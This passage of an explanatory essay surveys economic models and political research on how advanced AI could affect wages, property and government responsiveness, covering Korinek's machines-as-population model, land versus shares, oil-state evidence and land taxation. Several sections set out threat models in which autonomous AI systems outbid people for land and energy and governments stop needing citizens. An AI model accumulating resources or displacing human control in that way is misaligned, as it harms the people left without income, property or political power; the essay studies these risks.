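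The fixed factor also removes the lower limit on wages in the simpler model. Workers and machines now share the same land, so every extra machine leaves less for each worker. After full automation, the ratio of the wage to what people would earn without machines is:

((K + L) ÷ L)^−s

If each machine can do one worker's job and the owners of a resource in fixed supply receive 10 per cent of income, then with 99 machines per worker the wage is about 37 per cent lower than it would be without machines. This assumes that technology does not improve in other ways. Korinek and Suh find that if AI speeds up research, wages can rise along with other incomes.

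Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts more weight on bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that every task is essential, so total output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. In their simulations, automation speeds up because it leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Yet if AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075.

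A talk summary from Princeton (2026) describes three scenarios in which labour's share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks people do. If machines take over every task, labour's share goes to zero. If people permanently keep some tasks, capital's share goes to zero, because machines become so cheap and plentiful that nearly all spending goes to the scarce human work. If the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital keeps about a third of income, much as it does today. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, gives a present-day example of cheap machines taking up only a small share of spending. Computers are everywhere, but business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at about 4 per cent of GDP.

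Physical work may be among the last tasks left to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect that machines often need enormous computing power for things people find easy, such as moving about and handling objects. If essential physical work needs enough computing power, people keep that work for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. People keep the work indefinitely only if machines can never do it or if computing power stops growing. A shortage of chips or a legal limit on data centres could stop that growth.

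A smaller share of income need not make workers poorer if the economy grows fast enough. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) assumes that, without AI, income per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and labour would receive 60 per cent of it. If AI cut labour's share to 40 per cent within ten years, growth of about 6.2 per cent a year would leave workers as well off as they would have been without AI. If the share fell to 10 per cent, growth would have to be about 22 per cent a year. In Restrepo's model, no rate of growth would eventually be enough, because wages stop rising and the extra income goes to the owners of computing power.

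Total wages also do not show how many people earn them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job still needs a person unless machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a share b of all tasks, and a job has n core tasks drawn at random from them, the chance that it still needs a person is 1 − bⁿ. For a job with ten core tasks, this is 65 per cent when machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, but under 10 per cent when they can do 99 per cent. Close to full automation, the number of jobs and total wages shrink at the same rate, so the average pay of people who still have jobs need not fall, but everyone else would have to live on income from property or transfers.

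## Whether owning land, energy and capital would support people

People whose wages no longer cover their needs can still live on what they own. In the earlier example, a labourer with a large enough plot was safe from any rise in food prices. But land protects only people who own it and keep it, and AI may become a rich buyer of land. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled the competition for resources by treating machines as a second population that also needs them.

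### Machines as a second population

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow until they run short of food. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, extends the idea to machines. In his model, people and machines both supply work and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business. The machines don't need to be conscious to do this.

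Each population grows or shrinks according to how much its members get:

Number next year = G(x) × number this year

Here x is the amount of resources each person or machine uses, and G is a growth function, which differs between people and machines. Subsistence, s, is the value of x at which G equals 1, so that the population replaces itself. For a machine, s covers its power, repairs and eventual replacement.

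In the simplest version there is one good, and machines can do any work that people do:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is total output, and T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. The exponent α measures how much output depends on T. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive a share α of output as rent, and the rest pays for work by people and machines.

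Because T is fixed, it can support only so many people and machines. Korinek's "Malthusian frontier" is the set of lasting combinations in which the upkeep of both populations uses all output, so neither can grow unless the other shrinks. At one end is the "human maximum", the largest number of people that T can support. At the other is an economy of only machines, which Korinek describes as functioning well, with machines producing for machines. He rejects the common belief that businesses will always need human customers.

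Where the economy ends up on the frontier depends on who owns T. At the human maximum, machines consume only what their work earns, which just covers their upkeep, while people receive their own wages and all the rent. Korinek says people might own the machines in this case, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", and the numbers are the same either way. So in this model, the income that supports people comes from T. They gain nothing in the long run from owning machines, because more machines appear until each earns only its upkeep.

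Ownership is only one way to command resources. In his slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists others that bypass the market, including brute force and using superior intelligence to extract rents. He also suggests that large technology companies already resemble the machines he describes, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. A company that spent all its rent on new data centres would move the economy along the frontier just as an autonomous AI would, even though people legally owned the company.

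### How many people each share supports

Korinek's slides contain no worked numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Let T = 1, α = 1/2 and A_h = 1, and let each person and each machine need 1 unit of output a year. Output is then the square root of L_h + A_m L_m, half of which is rent and half pay. Without machines, L people produce √L and need L, so T supports 1 unit of people, which could stand for eight billion.

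Now suppose a machine is four times as productive as a person (A_m = 4) and people own all of T. A machine earns 2/Y, so machines multiply until Y reaches 2, where each earns just its upkeep. An output of 2 requires L_h + 4L_m = 4 and can maintain L_h + L_m = 2. Solving these gives 0.67 units of machines and 1.33 units of people. People's wage has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, but they have still gained from the machines because their rent has doubled, from 0.5 to 1.

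If machines own part of T, they also receive rent, which maintains more machines. Let φ be people's share of T. Each population's pay and rent must add up to its upkeep:

People: L_h = L_h/(2Y) + φY/2

Machines: L_m = A_m L_m/(2Y) + (1 − φ)Y/2

The table gives the solutions for several cases. Where there are no people left, the wage is what a person would earn.

| Machine productivity | People's share of T | People | Machines | Human wage |
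|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | All | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | All | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Half | 0.93 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 100 | All | 25.3 | 24.7 | 0.010 |
| 100 | Half | 18.9 | 56.2 | 0.007 |
| 100 | None | 0 | 100 | 0.005 |

When machines are 100 times as productive as people, a day's work pays less than 1 per cent of what a person needs. But if people own half of T, their population is almost 19 times what it was without machines, because rent provides over 99 per cent of their income. If their population stayed at 1 unit instead, each person would have nearly 19 times the subsistence level to live on.

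The share of T that supports 1 unit of people, as many as without machines, is:

φ = (2A_m − 3) ÷ (A_m − 1)²

This formula applies once A_m is at least 2, where machines start to pay for themselves at the human maximum. To keep the population they had without machines, people in this example need a smaller share of T as machines become more productive. They need all of it when A_m is 2, 56 per cent when A_m is 4, 21 per cent when it is 10, and 2 per cent when it is 100. If people hold half of T, their population is therefore smaller than it was without machines until machines are about 4.4 times as productive as people.

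These numbers are based on the assumption that people share the rent equally, as if they were one owner. In practice they don't, and even in the first row of the table, someone with no land earns only half of what they need. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42 per cent own no shares. Homes make up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own.

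A home may also contain less of T than its price suggests. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people in a city, and he expects both to matter less in an automated economy. The land under a suburban house might grow more valuable, but there isn't much of it. Owning a home meets a large part of a family's needs by protecting them from rising rent, but it doesn't provide food.

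### Three ways out

Korinek also considers the general case, with many goods and any production function, in which machines keep becoming more productive. He states that human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People stay at the human maximum, which means AI has no property rights.
2. AI has no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods people consume.
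3. Human labour is essential for making something that AI cannot do without.

The result for wages agrees with the example, but the result for the number of people seems not to. In the example, people who keep half of T increase from 0.93 to 18.9 units as machines improve. The difference might arise because the example has only one good and holds people's share of T constant.

Having several goods could make the outcome worse. If everyone needs a fixed amount of living space, half the land has room for the same number of people however good machines become, so the human population could not rise to 18.9. It would not fall to zero either, because people who kept a fixed share of every factor that their food and housing require could produce both without machines. In the example, half of T would support half a unit of people. They would trade with machines only if doing so left them better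 off. They might still be unable to support themselves if they had kept the wrong things, such as farmland without the water to irrigate it.

So the fall to zero probably depends on people losing their share. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) supports this reading. It says that people who could not transfer the scarce factors they own could go on consuming them however far prices rose. This would make little sense if the existence of several goods were enough to ruin them. But the slides do not prove the proposition or specify how ownership changes over time, so the sources do not settle the question.

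If this reading is right, condition 1 is stricter than people need for survival, since even a small share could support many of them. It may still be the safest condition, because a small AI holding can grow. If AI owned 1 per cent of the land and its holdings grew 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half in about 48 years. Trammell argues similarly that once most income comes from capital, human investors who persistently save more than others keep pulling further ahead.

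Condition 2 would hold if AI and people used different resources. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that this is partly true in the early stages, because AI needs materials such as silicon that matter little to most people. But people need land and energy for food and housing, and AI needs land and energy too.

Two finance researchers, Lo and Zhao (2026), examine Condition 3 with a biological model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They assume that AI systems which share software and hardware can all fail at once, and that people help to restore them. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population leaves it with less help after each failure. AI then declines too and does less harm to people. Under their assumptions, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, but does not guarantee that the population grows.

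Lo and Zhao doubt that such dependence would last, because AI systems that invest in repairing themselves can outcompete those that rely on people once that investment is productive enough. Restrepo's model raises the same doubt, since machines in it eventually take over some or all of the work in every bottleneck. Condition 3 would protect people permanently only if there were some work that AI needs and can never do, and no one has yet identified any.

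### How people could lose what they own

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people might benefit from AI at first but later be unable to afford land. They admit that following their account "requires a certain suspension of disbelief". The account assumes that advanced AI acts for itself, that people cannot or do not own it, and that the economic system otherwise survives.

At first, people as a whole gain. AI systems make many goods cheaper, and because there are few of them, they raise the prices of scarce resources only modestly. Some people already lose income because their skills are worth less. People who have what AI needs most, including programmers with the right skills, do very well.

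AI then multiplies because it gets better at producing things and needs fewer resources to maintain and copy itself. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this with Moore's Law, under which the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. People's need for food and space hardly changes. Growing numbers of AI systems bid up the prices of land and energy until ordinary people can no longer afford them. Korinek thought in 2018 that rising land prices in Silicon Valley and labour's falling share of income might be early signs of this. Both trends are consistent with his model but also have other explanations, such as limits on building homes.

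The population could then decline without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz say this could happen if more and more couples decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children, and had too few to replace themselves. Such pressure would be hard to recognise from a low birth rate alone, because birth rates are already below replacement in many rich countries, where people can afford far more than their grandparents could. Scarcity would be a more likely explanation if people were having fewer children than they wanted and gave the cost of housing as the reason.

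People start with nearly all the land, so AI has to acquire it from them. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people might sell. First, people may be less patient than AI. Suppose a field earns $100 a year in rent. That income is worth $2,000 today to an owner who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and $5,000 to an AI that discounts it at 2 per cent. Both would gain from a sale at $3,000. Second, AI may earn more from the same field. If it could make $150 a year there, the field would be worth $7,500 to it, and no human buyer could match its offer.

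People also sell land because they need money. Many of Bengal's smallholders sold theirs in 1943 to buy food. Anyone who loses a wage while prices are rising may have to do the same, even if they are patient and expect the land to rise in value.

People who sell their property may still be able to support themselves if they invest the money. But they may spend it, or their children may inherit nothing and have only their labour to sell. Each sale may be a reasonable choice for the owner, but if many owners sell, people as a group lose the property that supports them. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think it may be necessary to limit such sales.

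### Whether shares would do instead of land

A landowner who sells could buy shares in AI companies. Trammell thinks stocks will do better than ordinary houses, because companies' capital will become more productive and the houses will not. In his account, robots remain useful however many there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. *The Economics of Transformative AI* likewise describes a future where capital and intelligent machines could accumulate without limit. Korinek's 2018 model implies that owning T would be better, because machines in the model multiply until they earn only their upkeep, and the remaining income goes to whoever owns T.

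The disagreement is about whether a fixed factor eventually limits growth. If none does, shares can support people indefinitely, but otherwise only shares in companies that own land, power or something else competitors cannot copy keep their value. Many companies own such things, and their shares would be a claim on part of T. Someone who doesn't know which view is right would be safer owning both land and shares.

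It is hard to tell in advance what will remain scarce, and computing power is an example. In the economic model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), chips that are fixed in number do not necessarily stay valuable. In one simulation, better technology gets more and more service out of the same chips, and the rent their owners receive falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, the chips set a hard limit on total output, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. A family living on shares in a chip owner would be destitute in the first case and comfortable in the second.

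### Whether rents have to rise

In Korinek's simple equation, the owners of T always receive the same fraction of output, so rent must rise as machines produce more. That is an assumption, and Song's model shows how rents could fall instead. In it, people divide their spending between goods that AI produces cheaply, a good in fixed supply, such as living space, and everything else. The total rent on the fixed good is:

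Rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

M is the economy's supply of the basic resource, which AI uses to make goods and people also consume directly. qX is what people spend on AI's goods, and β/γ is how much they spend on the fixed good for every dollar they spend on everything else. If M is 10, β/γ is 1, and people spend 6 on AI's goods, the rent is 4. If AI's goods become so cheap that people spend only 2 on them, the rent rises to 8, because people use the money they save to compete for space. But if people buy so much more at the lower prices that they spend 8, the rent falls to 2.

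The equation follows from Song's assumptions. But Song used AI tools extensively to derive and write the paper, and according to its statement on their use, someone must still check all the proofs by hand. A greater limitation here is that AI in Song's model uses the basic resource but no land. It supplies households and never outbids them for land. The model is therefore a reply to the claim that cheap goods must make land expensive, but not to the claim that AI's own demand would do so. Growiec and colleagues leave land and energy out of their model, although they expect capital to need both once it becomes the bottleneck of growth.

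Song's model also suggests why land alone may not be enough. Once people have bought AI's goods, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of the land and their share of the remaining spending power. If the two count equally, someone with 2 per cent of the spending power and no land gets 1 per cent of the living space. Dividing the land equally would help people who have neither land nor money. But if landowners were otherwise poor, it could increase inequality by taking away land that made up for their low incomes.

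### New energy and resources from space

AI might also make the fixed factor less scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz think that AI might lift each resource limit in turn if it worked on them, much as people seem to have avoided running out of fossil fuels. They say that people use about 0.1 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, but the figure is closer to 0.01 per cent, since the world uses around 20 terawatts and receives about 174,000. There is far more energy beyond the Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

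How long these supplies would last depends on how quickly demand grows. Energy use could grow about 9,000-fold before it matched all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would take more than 450 years if use grew by 2 per cent a year, but about 26 years if it doubled every two years. Much of this sunlight falls on farmland, forests and the sea. Trammell suggests that land might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the world. Producing more energy could then leave less land for food, unless the panels were built in deserts or in space.

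Korinek's model gives a less obvious reason to doubt that new supply would be enough. If machines are four times as productive as people and own all of T, a person could earn only 0.125. When T doubles, machines multiply from 4 units to 8, and the wage returns to 0.125. Someone who owns nothing therefore gains nothing in the long run, however often T doubles. If people own half of the original T and half of the addition, their population doubles from 0.93 units to 1.85. Even if AI owns all of the addition, people who keep half of the original T increase to about 1.04 units, because the additional machines raise the rent on it.

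This assumes that AI multiplies until it has used up every new resource, which might not happen if, for example, chips remained scarce or governments limited data centres. Resources in space could also limit how much AI would pay for land on Earth. If an AI company could get the same power from orbit, it would not pay more for a field than it would save by staying on the ground. This limit would help people only if they could afford to pay as much. If AI did most of its expanding in space, it would have little use for the land that grows people's food, so condition 2 might be nearly true.

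None of this would happen quickly. Companies will buy farms as long as that costs less than launching power stations into space. New power stations on Earth also take years, and Tahoe's residents are waiting until 2028 for a replacement supply that needs no new technology. Supply can grow quickly during such a wait and still fall short. In the example where people own nothing, doubling T before any new machines appear raises the wage only from 0.125 to 0.18. T would have to be 64 times as large before someone could live on a wage, and the number of machines would have to stop growing in the meantime.

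What people own at the end of these years also depends on how they support themselves during them. A family with its own home and solar panels can wait for energy to become cheap. A family that sells its land to pay its bills will pay less for energy later, but it will no longer receive rent, and the new owner may have no reason to sell the land back.

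## Whether governments would still answer to people without economic power

People who could no longer live on wages or property would depend on a government willing to support them. Sen (1999) argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. The people whom famines threaten usually have little to sell and pay little tax. If governments protect them because they can vote and newspapers report their hunger, votes might also protect people whose work AI had replaced.

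### How elections prevent famines

Elections give a government a reason to prevent famine, because opposition parties will blame it for the deaths. A free press tells ministers and the public that people are going hungry. Most victims are poor, so a government can often save them by paying them to do public work, which lets them buy food.

A famine typically threatens less than 10 per cent of a country's people, so a government could lose all their votes and still win the next election. Sen answers that news of a famine turns much of the rest of the public against an "uncaring" government. His explanation therefore depends on well-fed voters being angry about other people's hunger.

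British India's last famine, in Bengal in 1943, came four years before independence. Sen says famines disappeared suddenly once India had a multiparty democracy and a free press, and he cites 1973 as a year when the country fed its people despite a natural disaster. China was ahead of India economically in many ways, yet nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958–61. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, and no opposition party or independent newspaper could challenge them.

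Preventing a famine is also cheap. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, reasons that the poorest tenth of a population may consume only 3 per cent of national output. A famine pushes their consumption below subsistence but not to nothing, so diverting about 1.5 per cent of output could restore it. Giving the whole population what the poorest tenth consume would cost far more, 30 per cent of output on the same figures. If AI made output ten times as large, this would fall to 3 per cent, but only if food, land and energy became no more expensive relative to everything else.

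Democracy has done less about slower kinds of deprivation. Sen says that India's democracy has been far less effective against chronic undernourishment and poor health care than against famine. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), life expectancy rose much more in China than in India. A gradual loss of access to land and housing might attract as little attention. If couples had fewer children because they could not afford a home, the harm would be harder for newspapers to show than a famine.

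### Famines in countries with elections

Famine struck Malawi in 2002 although the country had competitive elections and a comparatively free press. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) reports that turnout in the 1999 election was 94 per cent and that international observers judged the election substantially free and fair. Floods in 2001 cut the maize crop by about 30 per cent, and the price of maize then rose by 340 per cent almost overnight. Estimates of the death toll range from 300 to 85,000. The highest come from applying local survey results to the whole country, and Rubin concludes only that thousands died.

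Sen's mechanism partly worked in Malawi, because food was high on the political agenda. But Rubin thinks the government failed to respond because it was weak and depended on foreign donors, and its relations with them were getting worse. News also travelled less freely than you might expect from the number of newspapers. The state controlled the only national radio stations, and in a 2000 survey, 43 per cent of people said they never got news from newspapers.

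A famine in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 is a harder case for Sen's theory, because India's record inspired it. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses Bihar as evidence against him. Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) also counts a famine in Maharashtra in 1973, which Sen treats as a success in preventing famine. De Waal cites research that attributes the government's inaction in Bihar to the small number of people affected and their little political influence. If that is right, well-fed voters do not always protest on behalf of the hungry.

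De Waal finds that most famines, especially the largest, have struck countries where governments restrict free speech. Most of the exceptions killed fewer than 100,000 people. Some happened under governments unable to act, and others struck minorities with little political influence.

Another World Peace Foundation analysis covers 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened under autocracies without meaningful elections and eight under autocracies with unfree elections. The only one in a democracy was in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency. But full democracies have been rare in Africa, so few famines would have happened in them even if democracy did nothing to prevent famine. The count also depends on how the researchers classified countries and which famines they included. Since Nigeria is their only democratic case, they must have either classified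 Malawi as an autocracy or left out its famine.

Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* defends Sen by arguing that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. Daniel is wary of this kind of defence because Sen's supporters could say that any democracy with a famine was not functioning properly. He prefers a narrower claim, that a government has no excuse for a famine if it cares about its people and controls its territory. Kenya, for instance, has a very good record of preventing famine, although it was not a democracy for much of its history. If he is right, voting matters because it makes governments care about their people. It is unclear whether voting would still do this if governments no longer needed voters for anything else.

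### Why governments might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think that elections are only the visible part of what makes governments responsive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments respond to people partly because they need their taxes, work and military service.
2. AI could provide the revenue, the work and the force instead.
3. A government that no longer needs people loses little by ignoring them.
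4. Elections may continue, but they have less effect on what the government does.

The first step of the argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's history of European states. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising.

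AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do the work of police and soldiers and stop protests before they grew. Governments might adopt these systems even if they were not trying to avoid accountability to voters, because a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind its rivals.

Politicians might still officially make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them, and what existing law means. Voters could replace the politicians without changing much. An oversight board might not understand the AI's decisions unless it used more AI to examine them.

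Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what governments and companies gain from people. They argue that the powerful look after people who earn them money or can threaten their power. A school pays for itself partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Parents may always want their children to have a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one.

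Drago and Laine suggest that a rise in the share of government revenue coming from AI companies would be an early warning sign. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work. People could watch for this change long before anyone lost access to food or energy.

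Kulveit and colleagues also think that people in a rich economy could lose access to necessities. AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's account. Companies might also find it more profitable to serve AI and stop making resource-intensive goods for people or maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains they need to survive. Other things, including virtual worlds and drugs that make people feel content, might become very cheap, so a family could have plenty of entertainment even if it couldn't afford to heat its home.

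Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution, the obvious remedy, would give governments more power over people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. If citizens depend on the government's payments instead, it can threaten to stop paying them.

This argument seems to overstate how much a government's responsiveness depends on needing its people. Retired people in rich democracies receive large pensions although most no longer work or serve in the army. Many democracies have ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote. Swiss women, on the other hand, worked and paid taxes but could not vote in national elections until 1971. Economic usefulness therefore seems neither necessary for political influence nor enough to secure it.

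However, all of these countries still needed most of their adults to work. Younger voters also support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old, while the owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support people who had permanently lost their jobs. Countries that depend on oil income are the closest test.

### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets most of its money from resource income and little from taxing its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy loyalty, it pays for security forces, and growth based on oil may fail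 to produce the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

Evidence is mixed on whether taxation makes people demand a say in government. Ross describes research finding that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, demands for representation grew in the 1980s as foreign aid and money from workers abroad declined. But the Middle East specialist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the region had led to demands for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not made governments more democratic.

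Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier comparisons between countries could mislead, because something in a country's history might have made it both undemocratic and reliant on oil. They instead followed countries over time, using data that went back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

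*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data could show little about oil's effect. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Many oil states did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had seen, but countries without oil made much more progress.

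This suggests that it matters who collects the income from AI. If AI companies keep most of it, governments will still need other taxes, though the companies may gain political influence. If governments collect most of it to support people who have lost their wages, public finances will look more like those of oil states after 1980. Taxing AI could therefore help people economically while weakening one reason governments have to answer to them.

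But Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies became democracies, and the disempowerment argument is mostly about existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Latin American countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite having oil.

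In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik explain such differences by which activities institutions make profitable. Under "producer friendly" institutions, ambitious people get rich by starting businesses, and resource income gives them more customers and capital. Under "grabber friendly" ones, they can do better by fighting over the resource income itself, for example through corruption. The economists found that resource wealth slowed growth in countries with bad institutions but not in those with good ones. Not everyone necessarily shares in growth, so this result is only indirect evidence about who goes without.

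Some papers on AI exaggerate how badly people in oil states have fared. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil. The Gulf states are less generous to foreign workers, who are the majority of residents in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

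Equatorial Guinea comes closer to what Irwin and colleagues describe. It had about as much resource income per person as Oman between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had likewise ruled it since the 1970s. Yet most of its people remained extremely poor, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Their explanation supports the sceptics' view that power matters more than rules. If they are right, autocrats would also have less reason to provide welfare if AI made revolts easier to detect and suppress.

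Norway is better evidence that rules matter. It was a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil, and it then shared the proceeds. But about 70 per cent of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its citizens to work. No country has yet tested whether democracy lasts when hardly anyone's work is needed.

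### Taxing people off their land

A government that answered less to ordinary people could take their property without breaking any law. One way is to tax land that its owners are not using as profitably as AI would. Suppose a field earns a rent of R a year, investors want a return of r, and the government charges a yearly tax of t on the field's market value. Buyers will pay the price V at which the rent left after tax gives them their return:

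R − tV = rV, so V = R ÷ (r + t)

The table shows what happens to a field that earns $10,000 a year if investors want 5 per cent.

| Yearly tax on value | Price of the field | Tax paid each year | Rent left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $166,667 | $1,667 | $8,333 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

At 20 per cent, the owner keeps the title but loses four fifths of the income. Selling the field would not recover the loss, because its price has also fallen by four fifths. A family that lives on the field and grows its own food is worse off, because it receives no rent and must find $8,000 a year elsewhere.

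People could also lose their land without any change in the tax rate. If demand from AI companies raised the field's rent to $50,000, then with a 1 per cent tax its price would rise to about $833,000 and the tax bill to $8,333. A family with $6,000 a year in cash would have to borrow or sell. If it sold, it would at least receive the higher price, which could support it for many years if land elsewhere had not become as expensive.

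Changes in planning rules can do similar damage. A council might reserve an area for power stations and data centres and forbid anyone to live there. Residents would lose their homes even though they still held the deeds, and whether they received compensation would depend on the law. Bengal's government used similar orders in 1942 to remove rice and boats from coastal districts.

The same land tax could help people if the government shared the revenue equally. Someone who owned an average amount of land would get back what they paid, and someone who owned none would gain. In Korinek's model, people live mainly on rent once machines are productive enough, so a tax that spread rent more widely could keep many of them alive. The tax becomes dangerous when AI companies or the state keep the revenue.

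AI's owners might oppose confiscatory taxes if they are unsure how long they will stay ahead. If the law let more productive users tax idle owners out of their land, a company with better AI could later use that law against them. Their opposition would protect small owners only if the law had to treat all owners alike, and governments have often written laws that single out one group. Voters can also protect themselves, but only while votes still decide the law. In 1978, Californians voted to cap property tax at 1 per cent of assessed value and limit yearly increases in assessments to 2 per cent.

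### Replies to the disempowerment argument

AI might strengthen voters, since people with obedient AI could ask it to read proposed laws, expose bad ones and help them organise. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose influence even if every AI system obeyed its user. Companies would ask theirs to increase profits, and governments would ask theirs to compete with other countries. Voters with good AI advice would know more about what was happening, but they would still need a way to make the government change course.

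*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* raises the same concern as Drago and Laine and proposes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public are chosen by lottery to deliberate on policy. Companies would find it harder to cultivate the members because nobody could identify them in advance. But an assembly that only gives advice would be as easy to ignore as any other group of citizens. To solve the problem Drago and Laine describe, it would need powers that the government depends on, such as approving the budget.

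Spreading the income from AI more equally may not answer the objection either. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, complains that many readers mistook inequality between people for its main concern. It is also about whether people as a whole can still change their society. Even if everyone received the same generous payment, they could all depend on a government they had no way to replace.

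Irwin and colleagues accept much of the disempowerment argument and conclude that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's history supports acting early, because its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. People also have more bargaining power now than they would after full automation. Strikes still cost employers money, and some communities used their votes to contest data centres in 2026.

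Laws that people win early may not last. A later government that no longer needs its citizens could repeal the tax or let inflation reduce the payments it funds. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. An early settlement would be more reliable if it gave people something a later government could not easily take back. People who doubt they will get such a settlement have a reason to use their bargaining power before they lose it.

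## When scarcity leads to violence

People who expect to lose their bargaining power can strike, vote or go to court while they still have it, but some might fight instead. Fighting destroys part of what both sides want, so they would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that a fight would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to agree. Under his bargaining theory of war, an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from making a deal, not just that a resource was scarce or that somebody wanted it badly.

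### Deals that are better than fighting

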